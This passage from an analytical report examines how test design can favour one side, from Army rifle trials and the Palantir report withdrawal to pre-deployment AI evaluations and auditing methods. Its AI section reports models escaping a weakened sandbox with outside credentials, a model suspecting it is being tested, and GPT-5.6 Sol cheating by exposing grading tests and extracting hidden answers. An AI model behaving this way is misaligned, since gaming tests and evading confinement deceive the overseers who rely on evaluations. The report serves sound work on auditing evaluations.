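- The Infantry School and the Infantry Board had analysed some of the results subjectively, in a way that tended to favour the M14.
- Their reports mixed personal observations with the analysis, and the presentation and tone also tended to favour the M14.
- Some of their staff favoured the M14 so much that this "may have caused subjective treatment of test results".
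- The two higher commands that reported to the Army's leaders had adequately discounted the doubtful material.

The inquiry found favouritism in the analysis and writing but not in the running of the tests. It did not say whether the Army had chosen the right tests.

Everyday Marksman's blog post *1963* contains a much more damaging quotation. It comes from an Infantry Board memorandum from a planning meeting in late 1962, according to which the Board "will conduct only those tests that will reflect adversely on the AR-15". If the memorandum is genuine and means what it seems to mean, it belongs at the top of the scale and contradicts the Inspector General's finding about the instructions. But the blog took the quotation from someone else's timeline, and the quoted sentence breaks off in an ellipsis. Several agencies were at the meeting, so the Board may have been describing its share of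 a larger set of tests. The full memorandum and a list of the tests each agency ran would show whether it was. Until those documents are available, the Inspector General's inquiry is better evidence.

The Army's standard for judging the rifles deserves more suspicion than it has received. The U.S. Army's *Rifle Evaluation Study* (1962) set out both to determine what characteristics a rifle should have and to judge the competing rifles by them. According to the covering letter from the U.S. Army agency at Fort Benning, the heads of the Infantry School and the Infantry Board agreed with the study's doctrine and requirements. The Inspector General would soon find both bodies leaning towards the M14, and one of the competing rifles was a version of the M14 labelled with the Infantry Board's initials. People who already know the contestants can write requirements that suit their favourite, perhaps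 without noticing. An auditor would want to check whether the requirements changed from those the Army had issued before the AR-15 existed.

A test could also favour one rifle without anyone intending it. The U.S. Army's *Small Arms Test Policies and Procedures* (1968) cites a regulation of December 1962 that required methods to "prevent personal bias from influencing the results". But the Army had written its testing rules almost entirely for equipment it developed itself, and they gave little guidance on commercial products such as the AR-15. Each agency normally decided for itself how many rifles to test and how much mud or dust to use, and tended to follow habit. Habits formed by testing Army rifles could put a rifle developed elsewhere at a disadvantage.

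The Army's reason for keeping the larger cartridge is harder to classify. The Chief of Staff argued that introducing the AR-15's ammunition in Europe without consulting the allies would violate a NATO agreement. The agreement did exist, but the review panel found no evidence that anyone had raised the question with the allies, although the Army had been citing the agreement since the 1958 tests. When Britain proposed in 1967 that NATO study the smaller cartridge as an additional standard, every member voted in favour. Citing a constraint without trying to lift it is a poor excuse, but it doesn't prove that the Army wanted the AR-15 to lose.

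The favouritism probably had a limited effect on the decision. In January 1963, before the Inspector General reported, the Chief of Staff recommended buying 50,000 to 100,000 AR-15s for airborne, air assault and special forces units, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. The M14 remained the rifle for everyone else, partly because of cost, NATO and a new weapon under development.

### The withdrawn report on Palantir

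The dispute in the Palantir case was about the testers' report. Units in Afghanistan wanted to buy Palantir's software, which soldiers said helped them find roadside bombs, but the Army favoured its own system, DCGS-A. The Washington Times (2012) reported that in February General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army Test and Evaluation Command to judge Palantir's performance. The testers interviewed soldiers and, in their report of 25 April, generally praised Palantir and recommended that the Army buy its servers.

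The command then withdrew the report and issued a new version, dated 25 May, that left out the recommendation to add servers and the unflattering comments about DCGS-A. TheBlaze's *Congressman Battles Army Officials Over Why Soldiers Don't Have Bomb-Predicting Software* (2014) quotes the memo, which told recipients to ensure that all copies of the April version "are destroyed and not distributed". A House of Representatives committee opened an inquiry, as The Washington Times reported, and Odierno ordered his own investigation.

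The Army's 71-page investigation cleared the officers involved. In written answers to TheBlaze, the Army said the memo was meant to ensure that the report "properly reflected the strengths and weaknesses of Palantir" and that its recommendations matched its purpose. The investigating officer did not find that anyone was trying to "improperly advance" DCGS-A.

The order to destroy copies doesn't show why the command changed the text. Organisations sometimes withdraw faulty drafts, and this one's recommendation to buy servers may have gone beyond what Odierno had asked for. That explanation fits the criticism of DCGS-A less well, because that criticism bore directly on the choice commanders faced. The conclusion also came from one general investigating his own service.

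Another document counts somewhat in the Army's favour. On 1 August 2012 its top tester sent Odierno a memo that criticised DCGS-A for "poor reliability" and weak defences against cyberattack, according to The Washington Times. An office determined to protect DCGS-A would probably not have written it, but by then the newspaper had already exposed the withdrawn report. An auditor could learn more by comparing both versions of the report with the notes of the soldiers' interviews, to see whether the revision removed criticisms the soldiers had made.

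### What a losing bidder has to show

A bidder that challenges a US government contract before the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has to show that the agency treated the bidders unequally or departed from its announced criteria, but doesn't need to prove intent. It also has to show prejudice, meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. Bad faith is much harder to prove, because GAO presumes that officials act honestly and requires convincing proof that they did not.

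An auditor's figures can help show prejudice, meaning harm to a bidder's chance of winning. If a bidder lost by 3 points and the test design gave the winner a 5-point advantage, the bidder would have won under the reference design. If it lost by 20 points, the same fault probably didn't change the result.

GAO decided both protests in the opening section on the question of prejudice, meaning harm to the protester. Lockheed Martin won because the Air Force could not rule out harm, while Guidehouse lost because GAO found none.

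If a fault is visible in the published terms of the competition, the bidder must protest before the deadline for proposals. A company that notices an unsuitable test scenario but waits to see whether it wins anyway will usually be too late, even if its complaint is sound.

Courts can also correct a competition without deciding what anyone intended. Defense Daily's *Landmark Ruling Gives Palantir Second Shot at Providing Army's Data Management System* reports that, in a later case, Palantir won the right to a new request for proposals. Palantir relied on a law that favours commercial products over new development, so it did not have to prove that the Army wanted it to lose.

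### Keeping the designer and the contestant apart

Intent is so hard to prove afterwards that it makes more sense to keep interested parties away from the test design. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) reports, for example, that the board that authorised production of DIVAD, an Army anti-aircraft gun, included a former executive of the company that made it, and that officials withheld the gun's failures from the board.

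Under US law, the Pentagon's test office must now approve the test plan in writing before a major weapon undergoes operational testing, which means testing under realistic combat conditions. The law also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the test, unless they would operate, maintain or support the system in combat. The Army's 1964 rules provided much less separation. According to the U.S. Army review, a single command set the objectives of the main development tests, approved the plans and ran the tests.

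The current rules restrict the company more than the armed service, which may want the weapon just as badly. In the F-22 test, an Air Force wing flew the aircraft, while DOT&E approved the plan and observed. POGO's account of the two plans for the F-35 and A-10 test suggests that approval also depends on the judgement of whoever heads DOT&E.

If testers register their plan in advance, as companies do for drug trials, outsiders can compare it with the final report and see what the testers changed, without relying on anyone's memory. Registration won't reveal a design that favoured one side from the start, but it does record the date of each choice, which an auditor needs to apply most of the scale above.

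In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He said a review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law. The office must still approve test plans by law, so each remaining employee has about twice as much to check unless the office oversees fewer programs. For any test since then, an auditor should ask how long the office spent on the plan and whether any of its staff watched the test, because a signature alone may now be weaker evidence of careful review.

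## Who sets the tasks in pre-deployment AI evaluations, and what outsiders can see

An American AI developer needs no outside approval for its test plan, unlike the armed forces when they test a major weapon. The developer writes or selects most of the tasks, sets the budgets and thresholds, and decides whether the model has reached those thresholds. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

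### From the first test to the system card

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides on a release. The developer then reports its results in a system card. Because of the fixes, an early result may come from a different version than the one on sale.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol, and three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each kind, OpenAI separates the evaluations it used to judge a threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results counted. The separation also shows how much the developer controls, since moving a test to the informational list reduces its weight in the decision, perhaps to zero. An outsider can compare the lists in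 successive cards and ask about any test that was moved or dropped.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, quotes OpenAI's decisions that both models met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also decided that Astra, but not Sol, met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. These decisions are evidence that developers don't always arrange their tests to keep a model below a threshold. But OpenAI released both models with stronger safeguards, so it had less to lose by reporting that they met the thresholds than if doing so had blocked their release.

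OpenAI also changed how both models handle high-risk requests after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. An auditor should ask which published scores OpenAI measured after that change.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It explains them in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

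Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again did not classify the model as CB-2. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model from that classification. If the tests understated what Mythos 5.1 could do, that error may have carried over to the assessment of Opus 5.5.

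The judgement is harder to check when the threshold isn't a number. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes an account of an exercise in which teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Yet no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still placed the model below the CB-2 threshold.

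Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that outsiders don't know how high the number would have had to be to change it. An auditor would also question the time allowed and the software around the model. Fewer participants might have called the task impossible if the question had allowed a month instead of 16 hours. The teams also reported significant problems with the software, and better software might have raised the scores and brought the model closer to CB-2.

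Anthropic can also change the thresholds. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel chemical and biological weapons. A company may revise a threshold because the old wording was vague or because it has learned more about the danger. The auditor should compare the old and new wording and find out which scores the company had seen before it made the change.

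Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development due to AI. Mowshowitz disputes a similar judgement about Mythos 5.2, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate was for another internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close. When estimates are this close to a doubling, the choice of measure can determine whether a model is judged to have reached it.

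### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can bring tasks that the developer didn't choose. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of software tasks. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. It also provided a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and so influenced how the harness was set up. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account before METR published it.

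The harness guide probably improved the test, because outsiders who set up a harness badly will understate what a model can do. OpenAI's power over publication is harder to defend, even if it never used that power to remove an unwelcome finding. METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of its post, so readers could at least take it into account.

Evaluators can test some models without the developer's help. METR's web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a list of its evaluations, which marks those of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as partnerships and one of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. The makers of the DeepSeek and Qwen models publish many of them for anyone to run. Outsiders working without the developer can test a closed model only in the form available to the public, usually after release and with safeguards on.

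OpenAI has defined the job of outside evaluators rather narrowly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as ways to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about capabilities and safeguards, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them in much the same way. An evaluator who starts from the developer's claims may do excellent work and still miss a danger that the developer made no claim about.

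The developer also decides how much of the outside work appears in the system card. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, OpenAI said it reports outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, and another on AISI's tests of whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. Separate sections help readers see who ran which tests, but readers can't tell from the card alone what OpenAI considered irrelevant.

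Outside testers may also receive a different version of a model from the one released. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. But Mowshowitz quotes the system card, which describes METR's version as an early one, "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to check for a dangerous capability, but it would be the wrong test for a buyer who wants to know how well the released model works.

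### Three levels of visibility

Anthropic tested whether its models escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for running code. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Readers can't learn from these figures how Anthropic chose the scenarios, or whether it wrote others and discarded them. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its lower rate harder to interpret.

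An auditor with access can see more than the public can. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The table makes the same comparison for the main design choices. Its last column lists what an auditor may be unable to recover even with full access.

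| Design choice | Reader of the system card | Auditor with access | May leave no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Names of the tests, sometimes the number of scenarios | The tasks themselves, scoring rules, and tests run but not reported | Tasks that someone suggested or tried informally, then dropped |
| Budget and harness | Whatever the developer reports | Settings, logs and the history of changes | Why engineers stopped improving the prompts |
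| Model version | Name of the released model | Earlier versions and their scores | Quick trials of versions that the company has deleted |
| Threshold | Published wording and the decision | Drafts and internal reviews | What staff expected the model to score when they set the threshold |
| Outside tests | Names of evaluators and selected findings | Contracts, full findings and redactions | Evaluators the company considered but never approached |

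Dropped tasks are the most serious gap in what outsiders can see, because the checks on scenario selection need a list of the tasks the testers could have used. An auditor may find traces of dropped tasks in computing records, such as bills for running the model, or in old versions of the test code. If someone discarded a task before running it, it won't appear in either, so the auditor has to ask the staff.

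### What the reporting standards ask for

STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological evaluations by McCaslin and colleagues, asks developers to explain what capability a test measures and why that capability matters to the threat, and to give details such as a sample item. A reader can then judge whether the chosen tasks fit their purpose. But a developer can provide all of this without mentioning any tests it dropped. The three model reports from spring 2025 predate the current system cards, so the gaps in them can't show how well developers comply now.

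*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) proposes a short summary for general-purpose models. The developer lists the languages and the kinds of input and output tested, and gives the benchmark, score, metric and prompting method for each capability. The summary also has spaces for safety tests and outside risk assessments, and the developer should provide a way to challenge its claims.

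The researchers filled in sample cards from published information. For one small Qwen model, they found no stated metric for six of its 11 capability results, and no safety evaluations. This is one model, and not a leading one, but it shows that even a short form can expose gaps. The sample cards have no field for explaining why the developer chose these benchmarks or which others it ran, so a developer could fill in every field after picking only the tests that suited its model.

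*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers and presents a reporting framework that includes registering the design in advance and recording the protocol before the run. But the working system doesn't include the protocol as a field on the card. It draws on published sources and leaves commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, which a card can link to. It works this way because evaluators have tended not to fill in long forms by hand. An auditor who finds a well-completed card therefore still has to look elsewhere for a dated protocol.

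The team then applied the system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The findings are poor:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test;
- the typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the system looks for;
- only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark;
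- where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than the system's 5% limit in 51.9% of cases.

When a developer and a third party both reported on the same thing, the third parties filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers filled in none. The 98.2% figure matters most to an auditor because the sponsor-swap check needs at least two testers.

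These rates probably overstate how much developers conceal. The system collects results from databases and leaderboards, so it may miss a setting that a developer disclosed in a PDF. The 96.5% figure also includes results that lack only one setting. Reuel and colleagues measured reporting across public benchmarks in general, so the rates don't specifically describe the dangerous-capability tests in system cards.

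### Levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Readers can't verify a report from its contents alone, however detailed it is, so some researchers want auditors inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much an auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible, auditors would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception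 by the company.

The proposal recommends that auditors be able to "define evaluation metrics and criteria rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches", choose their methods, and widen the scope when problems emerge. Auditors with those powers could introduce new tasks, although the paper does not require them to. They would also judge the company against its own safety policy, regulations and industry practice. If the policy contains a weak threshold, auditors can confirm that the company applied it correctly, but would need to refer to regulations or industry practice to judge it weak.

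Brundage and colleagues want access to training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The computing records and interviews would do the most to reveal dropped tasks. Some of the group work for METR or Apollo, which would gain work from this kind of auditing, so they aren't disinterested. But they also oppose some arrangements that would be convenient for auditors. They call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an urgent search for alternatives to having the audited company pay.

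### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. It doesn't specify who must write the tasks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In some circumstances it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, who could use their own tasks.

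The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, goes further on outside testing. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to testing it themselves. There are exceptions, for example when they can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. This is the closest the European rules come to a routine check by someone other than the developer.

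California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer can meet this requirement using only tasks it chose itself. A law that requires an audit changes who controls the tasks only if it lets the auditor add new ones. An auditor who only confirms that the company followed its own safety framework leaves the company's choice of tasks and thresholds unchanged.

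### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond these duties in September 2026, when both promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. On 29 September, they and Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. These commitments are all voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators.

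Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator drew criticism. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, which it would pay directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Companies commonly pay their own financial auditors, and this needn't corrupt the result, but a second business relationship gives the evaluator more to lose from an unwelcome finding.

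The arrangement with METR is stronger and has several features of AAL-2. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

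Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report. SecureBio therefore currently has the weakest publication rights despite its specialist knowledge, although Anthropic said it would consider expanding those rights after the review.

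OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the research groups METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of its chief executive's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI gives each evaluator what it thinks the assessment needs, which can include model versions, source code, evaluation data and discussions with researchers. Evaluation data and source code would be valuable to an auditor of test design, but the auditor could examine only what OpenAI considered necessary.

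Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, a team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. OpenAI will supply selected model versions and the tools and computing power for independent tests. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

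That rule could matter a great deal for dropped tasks, because an employee's memory may be the only evidence that one existed. Staff also have to feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. METR had proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

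OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. They don't yet put an outsider in charge of the biological and cybersecurity tasks that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model has reached its thresholds.

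## Applying the checks to a developer's own task suite

Outsiders seldom write the tasks behind a threshold decision, but they can apply many of the earlier checks to the developer's tasks. A reader who has only the system card can run only a few of these checks. An auditor with access to the company can run most of them if the company kept its records.

| Check | Data it needs | In a system card? | Available to an auditor with access? | What a pass would show |
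|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Dated purpose, plan, changes and report | Partly: the purpose and the results | Yes, if the drafts survive | The design follows its stated purpose |
| Recount of scenarios | A score for every task, reported or not | Only for reported tests | Mostly, except tasks dropped before any run | No reasonable mix of the recorded tasks changes the result |
| DIF | Results on each item for many models from at least two developers | No | Rarely, because too few models exist | No single item stands out, though the whole suite may still lean |
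| Budget | Scores at several limits, and logs | Usually at one limit, if at all | Yes, with new runs | A realistic budget would not change the decision |
| Operators and harness | Hours of preparation, history of the harness | Sometimes a description | Yes | Better preparation would not change the decision |
| Human baseline | Recruitment, pay, permitted aids | Sometimes | Yes | The people had a fair chance |
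| Hidden versions | A dated log of every version tested | Rarely | Yes, if the log is complete | The lead is too large to be the luck of the best version |
| Sponsor swap | Another tester's results for the same model | Selected findings | Yes | The result doesn't depend on who ran the test |
| Intent | Drafts, letters, rejected alternatives | No | Partly, with interviews | The records contain no sign of a deliberate choice |

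The budget check is probably the most practical. It needs only one model, the existing tasks and money for longer runs, and nobody has to agree on what a fair task looks like. DIF is the least practical, since it needs results from many models and developers run their private suites on few besides their own.

A developer's task suite could pass every check in the table and still be unfair. Its tasks might all be somewhat harder than the dangerous activity they represent, or all need a tool that the model handles badly. Recounting those tasks won't reveal either fault, so someone has to test the model on different ones.

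### Comparing two successive system cards

A reader without access can at least compare a developer's latest card with the previous one. Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and the card for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. The table compares how Anthropic describes its cybersecurity tests in the two executive summaries.

| Design choice | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Direction of the change |
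|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks named | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, ExploitGym | None | Unknown |
| Tasks added or dropped | None mentioned | None mentioned | Unknown |
| Earlier models compared | Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | Towards a stronger comparator |
| Budget | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Harness | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Human baseline | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
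| Threshold | No level given | No level given, but no sign of "novel offensive capabilities" | Unknown |

This comparison shows no design advantage. Token limits belong in the body of a card, so the blanks are not faults in themselves. An auditor would fill them in from the full cards and then from the company's logs. Anthropic does not say why the four named tests are missing from the second summary. It may have dropped the tests or just written a shorter paragraph.

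Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. That result doesn't suggest that Anthropic chose tasks to make the new model look harmless, though it doesn't cover any evaluations that Anthropic ran and left out of the card.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 appear in both summaries, so an auditor can compare each model's scores across the two. Suppose Opus 5 scores 40% on a benchmark in the first card and 46% in the second. Because the model is the same, the extra 6 points must come from chance or from a change in the conditions, such as a larger budget or a better harness. If the newer model scores 10 points above Opus 5's old published score, 6 of those points may also come from chance or changed conditions. Subtracting them gives only an approximate correction, because a larger budget often helps newer models more.

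A developer can avoid the problem by running the old model again beside the new one. Help Net Security reports that in November Anthropic gave results for two models on CVE Rediscovery, its benchmark of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. The gap is about seven standard errors, so luck doesn't explain it. But a model's training data may cover more of these vulnerabilities if it is more recent, so the auditor would want both scores recalculated using only the vulnerabilities published after both models' training ended.

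A developer can also change the standard it applies from one assessment to the next. On automated AI research, Anthropic wrote on 1 September that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up the company's work was "in line with current trends". Three weeks later it wrote that its measures showed no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. A fixed doubling is the firmer standard, because a model can be in line with a steep trend and still be dangerous. Anthropic may have applied both standards to both models, and an auditor could check by asking for the two assessments.

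Other parts of a decision may rest on an earlier card. Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 relied on its similarity to Mythos 5.1. In July, Anthropic had likewise begun its risk assessment of Opus 5 by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5. An auditor should trace these comparisons back to the last model that the company judged mainly on that model's own test results, and audit those tests first.

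Some changes did not help the developer. In the 1 September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic also says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, which probably makes the tests harder to pass. In the same announcement, it reports that Opus 5.5 has the best score of any model so far on its automated behavioural audit. If that audit includes some of the new scenarios, the comparison is fair only if the older models faced them too.

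The final row of the table may stay blank even in the full cards. *Section 2*, an outside reader's notes on the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's policy since February 2026 relies less on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. This may lead to better decisions, because no single score captures a danger well. But the formula for design advantage needs a number to subtract. Without one, an auditor can measure how far a design choice moved the score but not whether it changed the decision.

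### Drawing comparable tasks independently

The best addition to these checks is a second set of tasks that the auditor draws without the developer's help. If the model does about equally well on both sets, the developer's choice of tasks probably didn't matter much. A higher score on the auditor's set suggests that the developer's tasks understate the model's ability, which is the error that helps the developer when the capability is dangerous.

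Suppose a model solves 10 of the developer's 50 tasks and 20 of the auditor's 50. The auditor first pools the two sets, which gives a success rate of 30 out of 100, or p = 0.3. The two-proportion test then divides the difference by the standard error it would have if both sets were equally hard:

z = (0.40 − 0.20) / √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 2.2

Values beyond 1.96 occur by luck less than 5% of the time, so this difference counts as significant. With 4 of 20 and 8 of 20, the rates are still 20% and 40%, but z is only about 1.4, and a gap that large would occur by luck about one time in six.

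Even 50 tasks per set is rather few. The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 2 to 38 points. The auditor would need about 80 tasks in each set to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points, and about 290 for a difference of 10 points (20% against 30%). These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the developer's 50 tasks are ten variations on each of five problems, the effective sample size is closer to five than to 50.

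The weakness of this comparison is that the auditor's tasks may be easier, in which case a higher score on them is not evidence against the developer's tasks. One remedy is to run other models on both sets.

| | Developer's tasks | Auditor's tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| Reference models, case one | 30% | 50% | +20 |
| Reference models, case two | 30% | 30% | 0 |

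In case one, all the models score higher on the auditor's tasks than on the developer's, so nothing suggests that the developer picked tasks its own model is bad at. In case two, only the model under test does worse on the developer's tasks, as an auditor would expect if those tasks suppress its score. Since all the models are given the same tasks, the auditor can compare them task by task, which reduces random error as matched pairs do.

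An auditor can use reference models to compare one model with another, but not to determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In case one, the developer's tasks may be harder than anything a real attacker needs to do. Every model, including the reference models, would then look safer than it is, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. To check whether the tasks are too hard, the auditor needs an independent measure of difficulty, such as how long each task takes a skilled person or the opinion of experts who know the threat.

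A sensible procedure would be:

1. The auditor and the developer agree in writing on the skill, the range of difficulty and the permitted tools.
2. The auditor's writers produce more tasks than they need, without seeing the developer's tasks or scores.
3. Experts rate the difficulty and relevance of all the tasks, mixed together and without labels.
4. The auditor draws a random sample that matches the developer's set on difficulty.
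5. The same team runs both sets with the same budget and harness.

In step 2, writers might copy the faults in the developer's tasks if they have read them, and may write quite different tasks if they haven't. The blind ratings in step 3 help with the second problem, but only for the features that experts think to rate. If the developer's fault was choosing tasks that are too hard, matching on difficulty will hide it, so the auditor should also report the unmatched result.

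A comparison can also put the newer model at a disadvantage. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used successive Claude models to look for bugs in its code. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted by Help Net Security, says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 across their scanning campaigns, although each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Because the later model had a harder task, the doubling would understate its improvement if both campaigns had similar budgets. This evidence is useful because Anthropic didn't choose Firefox's bugs, but Mozilla works closely with Anthropic and Grinstead gives no counts.

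### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

New tasks don't help if the scoring rule decides the result. The clearest case is METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

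| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If METR counted cheating as success, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6, but a fair ranking would have to apply the same rule to every model.

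METR's usual rule is the best candidate for the reference design because METR fixed it before Sol's results came in. It also suits measuring software skill, since an employer wouldn't pay for a program that passes the tests only by cheating. But the rule can understate the ability of a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly. Cheating also takes skill, and someone worried about hacking would want to count it separately.

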